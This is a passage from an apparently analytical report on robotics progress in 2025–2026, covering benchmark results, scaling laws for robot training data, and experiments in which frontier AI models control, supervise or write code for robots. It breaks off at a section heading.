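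Extra hours do not help a robot that fails whenever something changes. A warehouse operator can keep the shelves, lighting and containers the same, but people at home buy new pans and move the furniture. Unless a robot can apply what it has learned to new conditions, each change could mean more training. Robots show early signs of this ability in simpler household tasks. Physical Intelligence trained its tidying model on data from about 104 homes, and in new homes it did nearly as well as a model trained in those new homes.

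### Why robotics has no accepted trend line

METR can give the same programming tasks to models released years apart, but repeating a robot test requires a robot, a room and someone to put the objects back after every attempt. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* cites this expense as a basic difference from testing language models, because the alternative, large-scale simulation, is also expensive.

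Changes in hardware make results from different years hard to compare. RoboCup, a robot football tournament, has results going back to 1997, but most teams used to build their own robots, while many leading teams now buy a ready-made humanoid, as Yang (2026) reports in *Chinese team successfully defends RoboCup Humanoid title*. Better play may therefore come from better hardware, better software or both. The 6–2 score in the 2026 final compares only the two finalists, so it doesn't show how well either would have done against the winners of ten years earlier.

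Most published success rates come from the companies that make the robots, and many are based on few attempts. If a robot succeeds in 19 of 20 trials, its measured rate is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to almost 100%. To show with the same confidence that a robot is more than 99% reliable, a tester would need about 300 successes in a row.

Choosing which attempts to publish can distort results even more. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for an entry in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a yearly contest in simulated homes. The system completed 40.9% of attempts in ordinary evaluations. Taking the best result for each starting situation from all past evaluations raised the figure to 79.5%. The contest's rules forbid entrants to assemble results this way (BEHAVIOR Challenge, 2026), but a company that publishes only its best take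 makes a similar selection.

Shared tests on real robots avoid some of these problems. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at seven universities compared robot models two at a time on the same task. The first study covered seven models. By July 2026 the project had recorded 10,783 attempts, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026). *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* argues that such tournaments suit robotics because they need fewer expensive tests and make it harder to tune a model to a fixed set of tasks. But tournaments produce a ranking, which would stay the same if every model improved by the same amount, so they cannot show how fast the field is moving unless old models stay in the comparison.

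Contests also change their rules. AGIBOT, a Chinese robot maker, ran a manipulation track in 2025 and replaced it in 2026 with one that also tests planning (AGIBOT, 2026). Other tests are too new to show change over time. The World Humanoid Robot Games held their first household event in August 2026, with 38 teams tidying, folding and washing in a real apartment. If a human intervenes, the whole run counts as remote-controlled and its score gets half weight, according to *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (Tao, 2026). *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced a ten-task test with a simulated humanoid in November. Both tests could become useful measures if the organisers repeat them without major changes.

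### Household tasks in simulation, 2025 and 2026

The BEHAVIOR Challenge offers the best comparison between the two years. Entrants control a simulated two-armed robot on wheels, and the tasks range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. People who teleoperated the robot took about six minutes per task on average, and the organisers supply 200 of these demonstrations for each task. They test the leading entries on situations the teams have not seen. The main measure is the Q-score, which the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025) defines as the fraction of a task's goals that the robot achieves. A stricter measure counts only fully completed tasks.

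| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 100 |
| Simulated homes and other scenes | 3 | 7 |
| Time limit, relative to the average human time | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Winner's Q-score | 0.260 | 0.683 |
| Winner's rate of full completion | 12.4% | 48.2% |

The completion rate almost quadrupled although the time limit became stricter. The addition of possibly easier tasks explains little of the gain. In tests on the public situations, the second-placed entry in 2026, by He et al., completed 38.1% of attempts on the 50 original tasks and 43.8% on the new ones. The 2025 winner had completed 11.2% on the original tasks in the same type of test.

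The 2025 winners entered again and finished ninth. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) reports that longer training, bug fixes and other changes to the same basic model raised its Q-score on the original tasks from 0.260 to 0.371. The runner-up scored 0.588 on those tasks with a different kind of model, which predicts future video along with the robot's movements. The two teams had different resources, so the gap cannot be attributed to the kind of model alone.

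These results make a widely repeated figure out of date. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, April 2026) reported Stanford's finding that robots fail roughly 88% of household tasks, which matches the 2025 winner's failure rate in this contest. By November the lowest failure rate was about 52%, on a larger set of tasks.

The hidden tests can also be used to check teams' claims about their own systems. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports a completion rate of 45.4% on the public situations, but the system of the same name completed 32.0% in the official hidden test. The runner-up's rates were almost identical in the two settings, at 40.9% and 41.2%, so the hidden situations were not harder for every system. The lower official result may reflect tuning to the public situations, or the team may have submitted a different version.

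Even the hidden tests measure capability in a simulator, which is easier to work in than a home. The simulation pauses while the model computes, and the rules allow up to ten minutes for a single request. When Larchenko and colleagues used the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra on 14 hard tasks, a typical attempt took about 17 times as long as the simulated events, which would be too slow for a real robot with a pan on the stove.

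Performance improved greatly between the two contests, but two results give only one rate of change, and showing acceleration takes at least three. A test of old and new models on real robots has the same limit. In 20 trials on each of 12 tabletop tasks, the system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* succeeded 57.9% of the time, against 26.7% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a model from 2025. The newer system's developers ran this test.

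### The Beijing half marathon

The change was even more striking in Beijing's humanoid robot half marathon. In 2025 the winning robot took two hours and 40 minutes (Reuters, 2026), and only 6 of 21 entrants finished (Smithsonian Magazine, 2026). A year later more than 100 teams entered, and the winner took 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to the Beijing government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). That was several minutes faster than the human world record.

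In Beijing's humanoid robot half-marathon, speed improved more than reliability. The official winner ran about 3.2 times as fast as the previous year's winner, while the share of teams that finished rose from 29% to a little over 45%. Globeistan's *Humanoid robot wins half marathon* reports that 29 of the 47 teams that finished used remote control. Daily Sabah's *Humanoid robot outpaces humans in half-marathon Beijing race* (2026) reports that a remote-controlled robot crossed the line first, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but a robot that navigated by itself took the title under rules that weighted the results.

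Part of the gain may come from the larger field, since the best of 100 entrants will usually beat the best of 21. Fortune (2026) reports that the runners-up, at about 51 and 53 minutes, came from the same company as the winner, Honor, so the fastest times may reflect one company's engineering more than the abilities of humanoids in general. There are also results from only two races, and the winning time cannot keep improving at this rate, because another improvement by the same factor would require a robot to run at about 80 kilometres an hour.

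### Which ratings need revising

The case for a higher rating is strongest for laundry. Rivière and Denain kept it at the laboratory stage because no robot was folding the full range of basic clothing commercially. Weave's laundromat robots would normally count as a pilot, but the assessment excludes robots under human control. Whether laundry has reached the pilot stage therefore depends on how often Weave's remote specialists have to intervene.

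The evidence for tidying is also stronger than it was in February. In September 2026 Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were not in its training data. The robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. This is better evidence that the skills transfer to new homes than an edited video, though Figure ran the trials itself. The completion rate is too low for regular use, so the laboratory rating still fits.

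The simulated contest does not justify raising the ratings for cooking or cleaning a kitchen. Its entrants had 200 demonstrations of each task, while the cooking assessment allows fewer than ten for a new recipe. They also never handled real food, water or broken dishes.

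## Scaling studies: what more data does for robot learning

Figure's robots finished 56% of their tidying trials in unfamiliar homes, while warehouse picking succeeds more than 99% of the time. Scaling laws are one way to estimate how much of such a gap more training data would close. Several robotics groups published scaling laws in 2026, and their results show fairly clearly that more data helps. But these laws are a poor guide to when robots will become reliable, because small changes in the assumed curve enormously change the estimated amount of data required.

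### The log-linear law

The usual form in these studies is:

loss = a − b·log(hours)

The loss is a model's prediction error on recordings it was not trained on, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Researchers call the law log-linear because the loss falls in a straight line when the hours of data are plotted on a logarithmic axis. Every doubling of the data lowers the loss by the same amount. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours therefore lowers the loss as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, but takes ten times as much new data.

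The cleanest example is *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which collected 20,854 hours of video of people, most of it from head-mounted cameras in homes, shops and workplaces. Software estimated the wearer's wrist and finger movements and converted them into joint angles for a robot hand. The researchers trained separate models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours and measured how well each predicted the hand movements in 2,000 new clips. A log-linear law fitted the five results with an R² of 0.9983, where 1 is a perfect fit.

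Robot performance rose along with the quality of the predictions. The researchers fine-tuned each model on up to 100 teleoperated demonstrations per task and tested it on five tasks, such as moving fruit with tongs and transferring liquid with a syringe. The average score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000 hours. These scores include partial credit, so 0.71 does not mean the robot completed 71% of its attempts. For example, a robot that separated one card from a deck but failed to sort it got 0.5.

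The equation, loss = 0.024 − 0.003·ln(hours), cannot be correct as printed. It gives a loss of zero at about 3,000 hours and a negative loss beyond that, but this loss is an average of squared errors, which cannot be negative. Measuring the data in thousands of hours, or using base-10 logarithms, would give positive values without changing R², so the straight line may still describe the results well.

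A log-linear law eventually predicts a negative loss, so it can hold only over a limited range of data sizes. Five points are too few to show where that range ends. If the loss actually fell by about a fifth with every tenfold increase in data, the curve would flatten and never reach zero, yet a log-linear fit to its values at the same five data sizes would have an R² of about 0.998.

*UniWAM* (2026) claims a log-linear law for a roughly equal mixture of human and robot data. The developer Generalist AI also advertises models that "scale with physical interaction", but it is describing its own product.

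### From 300 to 30,000 hours

A lower loss is useful only if robots succeed more often. In *GE-Act 2.0*, AGIBOT's research team (2026) measured success directly on 100 short tasks, such as closing a drawer or stirring water with a spoon. One main part of the model predicts how the scene should look a moment later, and the other works out which movements would produce that change. The team trained four versions on increasing amounts of data and gave each ten attempts at every task on each of two robots. The rooms, lighting and objects were new to the models, which the team did not fine-tune for individual tasks.

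| Hours of data in the final training stage | Success on the G1-OP robot | Success on the G2-90D robot |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 17.1% | 13.4% |
| 1,200 | 22.6% | 21.0% |
| 5,000 | 27.3% | 23.5% |
| 30,000 | 44.1% | 31.1% |

The second robot improved by 17.7 percentage points even though it supplied less than 2% of the data, which suggests that much of what the model learned from other sources carried over to it.

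The first robot gained 27 points over two tenfold increases in data, or 13.5 points for each. At that rate, going from 44.1% to 99%, a gain of 54.9 points, would take about 4.07 more tenfold increases. That would be roughly 350 million hours of data, or 40,000 years of continuous recording.

This figure is useful mainly as a warning against such calculations, because the same line reaches a 100% success rate at about 415 million hours and then rises past it, which is impossible. A curve that levels off would be more realistic, and several such curves are possible. The table applies four assumptions to the first robot's results.

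| Assumption | Data needed for 99% success |
|---|---|
| Success keeps rising at its average rate from 300 to 30,000 hours | 350 million hours |
| Success keeps rising at its rate from 5,000 to 30,000 hours | 10 million hours |
| The odds of success keep nearly doubling with every tenfold increase | 480 billion hours |
| The failure rate keeps falling by 18% with every tenfold increase | about 10²⁵ hours |

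The first, third and fourth assumptions all match the results at 300 and 30,000 hours exactly. They differ only between and beyond those points, and four data sizes are too few to determine what happens there.

Results also depend on the choice of test. In EgoScale, the average score rose by about 31 points for each tenfold increase in data. If that trend continued, the robots would reach a perfect score at only about 170,000 hours of data, but they had demonstrations of each task and received partial credit.

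### What changed besides the amount of data

The AGIBOT team trained each version until it had gone through its data once or reached a limit on computing time. Versions with more data could therefore also receive more computation, and the team says the comparison does not isolate the effect of data. All four versions started from the same parts, pretrained on 39,000 hours of video and 32,000 hours of robot movements, so the "300-hour" model was trained on far more than 300 hours of data in total.

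A smaller experiment suggests that computation alone does not explain the benefit of extra data. In *LAPT-Scale*, Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 hours of human video and then on robot data. It succeeded in 85.0% of attempts at three real tasks, compared with 55.0% for a version trained only on the robot data. When that version received extra training to match the first model's computation, its success rate was 53.3%.

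Better methods can also improve performance from the same amount of data. In *IronMind*, the robot maker XPENG Robotics (2026) compared two ways of describing hand movements to a model trained on 10,000 hours of mostly human video. The success rate was 26.7% when movements were described relative to the robot's torso and 55.0% when they were described relative to the camera, which is how the video records them. AGIBOT's first robot needed a hundred times as much data for a gain of about that size. The tests were different, so the two gains are not strictly comparable, but a forecast based only on hours of data would miss this kind of improvement.

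The mix of skills in the data matters too. The data for *GE-Act 2.0* included 824 hours of wiping but only 65 hours of sweeping, a similar movement. The robots succeeded at 76.7% of wiping attempts and 3.3% of sweeping attempts. They failed all 240 attempts to work a zip, a skill with only 16 hours of data. Across 19 groups of skills, the correlation between hours (on a logarithmic scale) and success was 0.80. Some of this correlation may arise because easy skills are also easier to record in large quantities. Even so, another million hours of wiping data would probably do little to improve the robots' success with zips.

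### When the loss improves and the robot does not

*IronMind* also shows why a smooth loss curve can mislead. Loss fell roughly log-linearly across five amounts of pretraining data from 250 to 10,000 hours, but the success rate on a real humanoid did not improve as steadily. XPENG tested six tasks involving unfamiliar objects or instructions, with ten attempts at each. The robot succeeded in 5.0% of attempts without pretraining, at most 11.7% with any amount up to 5,000 hours, and 55.0% with 10,000 hours.

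Anyone extrapolating from the success rates of the first four models would have expected little from the fifth. The way errors compound over several steps may explain the jump. In a task with five independent steps, raising the success rate of each step from 60% to 90% raises the rate for the whole task from about 8% to 59%. XPENG's results cannot confirm this explanation, and a single jump is not enough to predict the success rate at 20,000 hours.

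More data can also coincide with worse performance. Xiang and colleagues compared three ways of labelling the movements in the same human videos. One used hand-tracking software, and the other two used models that infer compact codes from the change between video frames. They trained one of these models themselves, and the other, DreamDojo's, came from another group. Robot data and later training were the same in every condition.

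| Labels | No human video | 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand tracking | 55.0% | 58.3% | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| DreamDojo's frame-change codes | 55.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% | 76.7% |
| LAPT-Scale's frame-change codes | 55.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% | 85.0% |

When the labels came from hand tracking, the robot did no better after training on 5,000 hours of video than after training on none. The researchers suspect that the tracker produced plausible but wrong estimates when an object hid the hand or the camera moved, and that the robot model learned those errors. This would explain why the same extra video helped when the labels came from changes between frames.

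The evidence for that explanation is limited. Each percentage comes from 60 attempts, 20 at each of three tasks, and results for individual tasks varied widely. On a task with a cup, the hand-tracking model succeeded 50% of the time after 1,000 hours, 100% after 3,000 and 40% after 5,000. These swings suggest that chance differences between training runs may have affected the results. It is safer to conclude that extra data does not guarantee improvement, even when the other training data stay the same.

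### Why precision may need far more data

Factory work needs less transfer than housework but often more precision. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, studied the need for precision in simulation. In their main task, a robot arm pushes a square peg into a square hole. They varied the clearance, which they call P, from 10 millimetres down to 4. A scripted program with access to the exact position of every object supplied the demonstrations.

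At any given clearance, the failure rate followed a power law:

log(1 − success rate) = a·log(N) + b

N is the number of demonstrations, and a and b are again fitted constants. With a clearance of 10 millimetres, a was −0.72, so halving the failure rate takes about 2.6 times as many demonstrations. At 4 millimetres, a was −0.19, and halving the rate takes about 38 times as many. Cutting failures tenfold would take 25 times as many demonstrations at 10 millimetres and about 180,000 times as many at 4 millimetres.

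A second law describes how many demonstrations a robot needs to reach a fixed success rate as the clearance shrinks:

log(N) = m/(P − c) + n

Here m and n are fitted constants, and c is the smallest clearance the system can approach. N grows exponentially in 1/(P − c), so it rises without limit as P approaches c, and no amount of data gets the system past c. For the peg task, c was 2.35 millimetres. The next table gives the number of demonstrations the law implies, calculated with base-2 logarithms because the constants in the two laws agree only in that base.

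| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | about 430 | about 2,300 |
| 6 mm | about 1,000 | about 39,000 |
| 5 mm | about 1,900 | about 300,000 |
| 4 mm | about 7,300 | about 28 million |

The larger numbers are extrapolations, since the researchers give 200 to 2,000 demonstrations as examples of the amounts they trained on. Where those amounts did not reach a target success rate, they used the first law to estimate how many demonstrations it would take. They then fitted the second law to these estimates, choosing the value of c that fit best. The R² values, almost all above 0.97, therefore make the second law look better tested than it is. The general pattern is better supported, because extra demonstrations also helped less when tolerances were tighter in two other tasks, stacking blocks and rolling a ball to a target.

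The limit c depends on the whole system. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised it from 2.35 to 3.85 millimetres, which would make even a 4-millimetre clearance almost unachievable. Cleaner demonstrations lowered it to 1.27 millimetres. The program that originally generated the demonstrations made several small corrections at the edge of the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time at a clearance of 5 millimetres. Its replacement pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time, but the researchers kept only the successes. These movements were less ambiguous and so apparently easier to imitate. An engineer near the limit may therefore gain more from improving the camera or changing how people demonstrate the task than from collecting more recordings.

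Xu and colleagues have not tested these laws on physical robots. They also studied only imitation learning, so a robot that learns from its own attempts might follow different laws.

### The dispute over missing data

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that robots have far less training data than language models. The size of the robot datasets supports his claim. The video in EgoScale, one of them, would take only about 2.4 years to watch nonstop. Developers can reduce the need for robot data by starting from frontier models.

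Human video is the most developed reply to this argument. EgoScale's footage covers 9,869 places and 6,015 tasks, far more variety than a laboratory could easily set up for teleoperated robots. After training a model on this footage, the researchers added 50 hours of human recordings and only four hours of robot recordings, both made with matching cameras. With one robot demonstration and 100 human ones per task, the robot then scored 0.88 at folding a shirt and 0.55 at unscrewing water bottles. Models trained without the large video collection, or without the four-hour robot set, failed at both tasks. Counting only robot data therefore overstates the shortage, although the robot recordings were still essential.

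Pretraining on human video also seems to help most when conditions change. Xiang and colleagues gave the same demonstrations of four harder tasks to two pretrained models (their own and Physical Intelligence's π0.5) and to a specialist model without that broad pretraining. In familiar conditions, both pretrained models succeeded 85.0% of the time and the specialist 60.0%. When the object positions, lighting or background changed, their model still succeeded 70–75% of the time, while π0.5 fell to 40–50% and the specialist to 15–20%.

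Brooks raised a different objection in September 2025, arguing that video cannot teach robots to be dexterous because it does not record touch. A video may show fingers closing around a syringe, but not how hard they press or the slight slip that makes a person tighten their grip. If robots need this information to be dexterous, more video will not be enough.

The EgoScale robot is evidence against the strongest version of Brooks's argument. It used tongs, turned bottle caps and operated a syringe with three cameras and no touch sensors. But its average score was well short of what regular use would require, and none of these studies compares the same robot with and without touch. The results are therefore compatible with a weaker version of the argument, in which cameras are enough for occasional success but not for high reliability. The precision experiments showed a similar pattern when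 the wrist camera was removed. The robot could still learn the looser fits, but the tightest clearance it could approach was much wider.

Simulation can produce demonstrations cheaply and include contact forces, although friction remains hard to reproduce. The precision results suggest that even simulated demonstrations would not be enough near a system's limit, where the number required grows faster than any developer could generate them.

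Robots at work would provide data on real contact and real mistakes. AGIBOT's model can already use failed attempts and recordings from deployed robots to learn which movements lead to which changes in a scene. A fleet of 100,000 robots, each recording ten hours a day, could collect 350 million hours in less than a year. But if they all folded towels, most of those hours would be nearly identical. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which success in new places depended much more on the variety of objects and settings in the training data than on the number of demonstrations in each. To provide that variety, the robots would need to work in many different places, including some where they are not yet reliable.

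## Experiments: whether general-purpose AI models make robots better

Varied robot data is slow to collect, and frontier models may offer a way around the problem. They have already learned a great deal about objects, instructions and software from text and images. They could help robots in five ways:

- supplying the visual and language knowledge inside a robot model
- controlling a robot directly, one movement at a time
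- writing the program that controls a robot
- supervising a robot model and correcting its mistakes
- helping researchers build simulations and better training methods

In August 2026 Michael argued that robotics mainly uses the first of these, along with general lessons about scaling up training, and otherwise depends only weakly on progress in frontier models. She also thinks this could change abruptly. Above some capability threshold, a frontier model might control robots well by itself, or improve training so much that developers no longer need most of the data they now collect. Scaling laws for robot data would then underestimate how fast robots could improve.

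### Visual and language knowledge inside robot models

In 2022 Google researchers built SayCan, which used a language model to break a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps like getting a rag. Other software turned each step into movement. A year later Google's RT-2, the first vision-language-action model, combined planning and movement in one model, as Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* recounts. The researchers took a model that could already interpret images and text and trained it on 130,000 robot demonstrations until it could output positions for the robot's gripper.

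The largest version of RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, was the most capable, but it needed four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second. Later developers chose smaller models. Physical Intelligence's π0, for example, takes 73 milliseconds to plan a second of movement. The largest robot models in wide use have about 15 billion parameters, while estimates for the frontier model GPT-6 Astra are in the trillions.

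Michael explains why a new frontier model rarely leads to a better robot model. Once the vision-language part can reliably identify the objects on a table and understand the instruction, further improvements in language or vision don't necessarily produce better movements. RT-2 suggests speed is another reason. Its largest version worked best but was too slow for many tasks, so the fact that today's models are small doesn't prove that larger ones wouldn't help. Understanding Robots describes small models as adequate for moving boxes or folding packages, but not for unpredictable places where a robot has to plan further ahead.

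### Anthropic's tests of direct control

Anthropic has tested several of the other routes. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) evaluated twelve models from five developers on simulated robots, including simple machines, such as a pendulum that has to stay upright, as well as a four-legged robot, a humanoid and an arm. They also ran a few trials on a real four-legged robot.

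They varied the method of control as well as the body. A model might send commands to the motors at every step, write a Python program to send them, or use reinforcement learning to train a small neural network to send them. It might also give simpler commands, such as "walk forward", to a pretrained controller.

A composite score averaging results across nearly all the robots and tasks rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. The score has no natural unit, so the results for individual robots are more informative.

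| Simulated robot | Method of control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | Direct motor commands | Opus 4.6 kept it balanced but could not make it stand up |
| Four-legged robot | Python program | Three Claude models kept it balanced for nearly two seconds |
| Four-legged robot | Commands to a trained walking controller | Models completed simple navigation tasks, and the best scored 54 out of 100 overall |
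| Humanoid | Motor commands, a program or a newly trained network | No model made it stand up from a collapsed position |
| Arm | Direct commands to move the gripper | The best model completed 5.5% of tasks |

The models are too slow to control legged robots in real time. That would require about 83 commands a second, and the models produced 0.2 to 0.4 a second without extended reasoning, so they would have to become roughly 200 to 400 times faster. At their present speed, a real robot would probably fall before the second command arrived.

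Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulation while a model worked out its next command, to test whether the model could choose the right movement regardless of how long it took. The scores for the legged robots and simple machines are an upper bound on what the same models could do in real time with the same tools, because nobody can pause a real robot while it is falling. Slowness cannot be the only problem, because even with the pauses no model made the humanoid stand up.

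The arm's simulation ran without pauses, since an arm fixed in place does not fall over while it waits, so the 5.5% figure is not an upper bound of this kind. It comes from 200 attempts at 40 kitchen-like tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. After each movement, the model received camera images and readings from the gripper's force sensors, but never the objects' coordinates. Understanding Robots reports that MolmoAct, a specialised robot model, scores 86% on these tasks.

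Much of the difficulty was in judging where objects were. In a further test on ten of the arm tasks, the researchers gave Mythos Preview a marker that it could move around the gripper camera's image to learn which object was at that point and how far away it was. Its success rate rose from 6% to 32%. A compass reading helped every model steer the four-legged robot, while extra reasoning made little difference for most models. A test without such tools can therefore make a model look much less capable than it would be in a well-designed robot system.

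The models showed the same weakness when they controlled a real four-legged robot. Opus 4.6 detected a small bin ahead, incorrectly classified it as safely to the left, and walked the robot into it. Grok 4.1 Fast mistook a table's reflection in a glass door for the table and sent the robot charging towards the door. No model could complete a loop of the office corridors using vision alone. In the Loop, a newsletter about AI, also reported that none of the leading models of 2025 scored above 40% at steering a robot to fetch butter from another room, a task people completed almost every time.

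### Why supervising a robot model often made it worse

Berman and colleagues also let each frontier model supervise MolmoAct. MolmoAct proposed the arm's next movement, and the frontier model could accept it, change it or replace it. All the frontier models did far better this way than when they controlled the arm alone, but still worse than MolmoAct did without a supervisor.

The frontier models were overriding good proposals. Mythos Preview had the highest composite score of any model, but it supervised these tasks less well than Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 because it interfered more often. When a robot model already succeeds 86% of the time, a supervisor can spoil far more attempts than it can rescue. If it spoiled a fifth of the attempts that would have succeeded and rescued a fifth of those that would have failed, the overall success rate would fall from 86% to about 72%. On tasks that the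 robot model always fails, the same supervisor would raise the rate from zero to 20%.

The researchers also found some evidence of this benefit. They created three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed on its own. Several frontier models completed some of them when acting as supervisors, but only Mythos Preview solved a significant portion. Each model had just 36 attempts, and the researchers describe the improvement as small.

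A good supervisor has to recognise when the robot model is about to fail. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 could not do this, and followed MolmoAct's proposals about as often on the new tasks, where it was useless, as on the familiar ones. Opus 4.5 and later Claude models relied on it much less on the new tasks, though they often could not find the right movement themselves.

### Writing control code

Having the model write a program avoids much of the speed problem, because the program can run quickly once written. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The seven main tasks were simulated and included stacking cubes, inserting a peg and passing an object from one robot arm to another. Each model had 100 trials per task in each version of the test.

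For comparison, seven of the researchers wrote programs using the same commands as the models. Their programs succeeded 88.5% of the time on average, and no model matched this in a single attempt. The comparison favored the people because they had at least two years of experience in robot programming and could debug their work before the test.

The models' success depended heavily on how much of the work engineers had already done. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* describes a ready-made command that grasps an object and lifts it. Without that command, a model has to write code that finds the object in an image, works out its distance, plans a grip and calculates the joint angles. Average success fell steadily as Fu and colleagues replaced ready-made commands with basic ones. A high score on such a test may therefore reflect the engineers'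 work as much as the model's ability.

Most models did better when they could read error messages and printed measurements and then write more code. Adding camera images made them do worse than with text feedback alone, perhaps because developers rarely train models to reason about code and images of a physical task together. Written descriptions of what had changed in the image worked better than either.

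The researchers used this finding to build CaP-Agent0, which reads such descriptions, reuses functions from earlier successful programs and combines nine candidate programs at each turn. Using only basic commands, it matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks. The comparison favored the AI system, which could correct itself during a trial, while each human-written program ran only once.

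Fu and colleagues also compared CaP-Agent0 with Physical Intelligence's robot model π0.5 on 30 simulated tasks, which they altered in two ways. When they swapped the objects' positions, CaP-Agent0 succeeded in about 20% of attempts and π0.5 in about 25%. When they changed the instruction to call for a different object, CaP-Agent0 succeeded in about 16% and π0.5 in less than 1%. A frontier model's grasp of language therefore helped the system handle new instructions, but it still failed in most of these attempts, so understanding the instruction was only part of the problem.

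### Programming a robot dog with and without Claude

Anthropic has also tested models' programming skills on real robots. In an August 2025 experiment described in its *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees with little or no robotics experience had a day to make four-legged robots fetch beach balls. The organisers randomly assigned them to two teams of four, and only one team could use Claude.

The experiment had three phases. In the first, the teams steered their robots with the manufacturer's controller, and neither team used Claude. In the second, they had to connect their own computers to the robot's camera and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and write a program for steering the robot. In the third, they had to write a program that found and fetched the ball without human control.

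The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without it believed some incorrect information it found online and abandoned the easiest method until the organisers gave it a hint. That team was faster at writing the steering program and at tracking the robot's position, though the program was harder to use. Neither team's robot fetched the ball by itself.

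With only two teams, differences between their members could explain much of the gap. All the participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing access probably slowed them more than it would have slowed people who had never relied on it.

Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) removed the human teams in the follow-up, *Project Fetch*, and gave most of the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 in three trials. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task. Before the 2025 experiment, the organisers had found that Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

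| | Team without Claude, 2025 | Team with Claude, 2025 | Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| All five tasks in the follow-up's comparison | Not completed | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Fetching the ball autonomously | Not completed | Not completed | Not completed |

Opus 4.7 was nearly 19 times as fast as the team with Claude on the four shared tasks. Its program could position the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. A person steering by hand sees the ball drift and adjusts the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball successfully, so the robot was capable of the task.

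Ilie and colleagues attribute the improvement to general scaling rather than to any special effort on robotics. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, sees this as a sign that smarter general models could make robots less brittle as a by-product. He is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he has an interest in that conclusion. The results support his conclusion for the software around a robot, such as code that connects to a camera or detects a ball. They provide little evidence about movement, because the robot already had a walking controller and the experiment did not test lower-level control.

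### GPT-6 Astra and robot arms

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after both of Anthropic's 2026 studies. Much of the evidence about its robotics skills comes from demonstrations. In one, an OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image, which took five iterations according to Understanding Robots. 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes another, in which a Carnegie Mellon researcher gave Astra a video of a person doing a new task and the arm did the task on its first try. Other clips show Astra slicing cucumbers and driving a car in a car park. The demonstrations show what Astra can do on a good attempt, but not how often it fails.

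Repeated tests show large gains on some tasks and poor results on others. Robocurve, a start-up that tests frontier models on real robots, found that the success rate for putting a block into a bowl rose from 5% with Claude Fable 5 to 95% with Astra, according to Understanding Robots. 虎嗅网 reports 19 successes in 20 attempts at this kind of task, but only 2 in 20 at fitting a round puzzle piece into its slot. A block can land almost anywhere in the bowl, while the puzzle piece requires exact positioning and control of force. Twenty attempts is a small sample, but the difference between 19 and 2 is too large to be chance.

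Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested Astra on a two-armed robot for Toloka, a company that sells training data. When Astra chose movements based on what it saw, it succeeded 90% of the time at a task that involved choosing the right object, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When Astra could only choose from a set of predefined motions described in text, it succeeded 25% of the time on a simpler test. Ready-made commands had helped the models in *CaP-X*, but a fixed set of motions may limit a model that can see well enough to choose its own. The two studies used different robots and tasks, so this is only a possible explanation.

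Each episode in Toloka's test cost about $5. If each episode moved one object, a robot moving 60 objects an hour would cost about $300 an hour in model fees alone, many times a warehouse worker's wage.

Astra is also too slow for most robot work, because it pauses for several seconds to plan each movement. Claude Opus 5 had the same problem in August. It took seven minutes to put a block into a bowl covered with a piece of paper, while a specialised robot model took seven seconds.

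A fixed arm can wait for its next command, and conventional software can handle the fast part of the work. In the arm demonstrations, Astra chose where the gripper should go, and the software calculated the joint angles needed to reach that position. Splitting the work this way is harder with a legged robot that has no trained walking controller. 虎嗅网 reports that when someone tried to have Astra directly control a four-legged robot's walk at 50 commands a second, the run lasted only five seconds because the model could not keep up.

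### Helping researchers train robots

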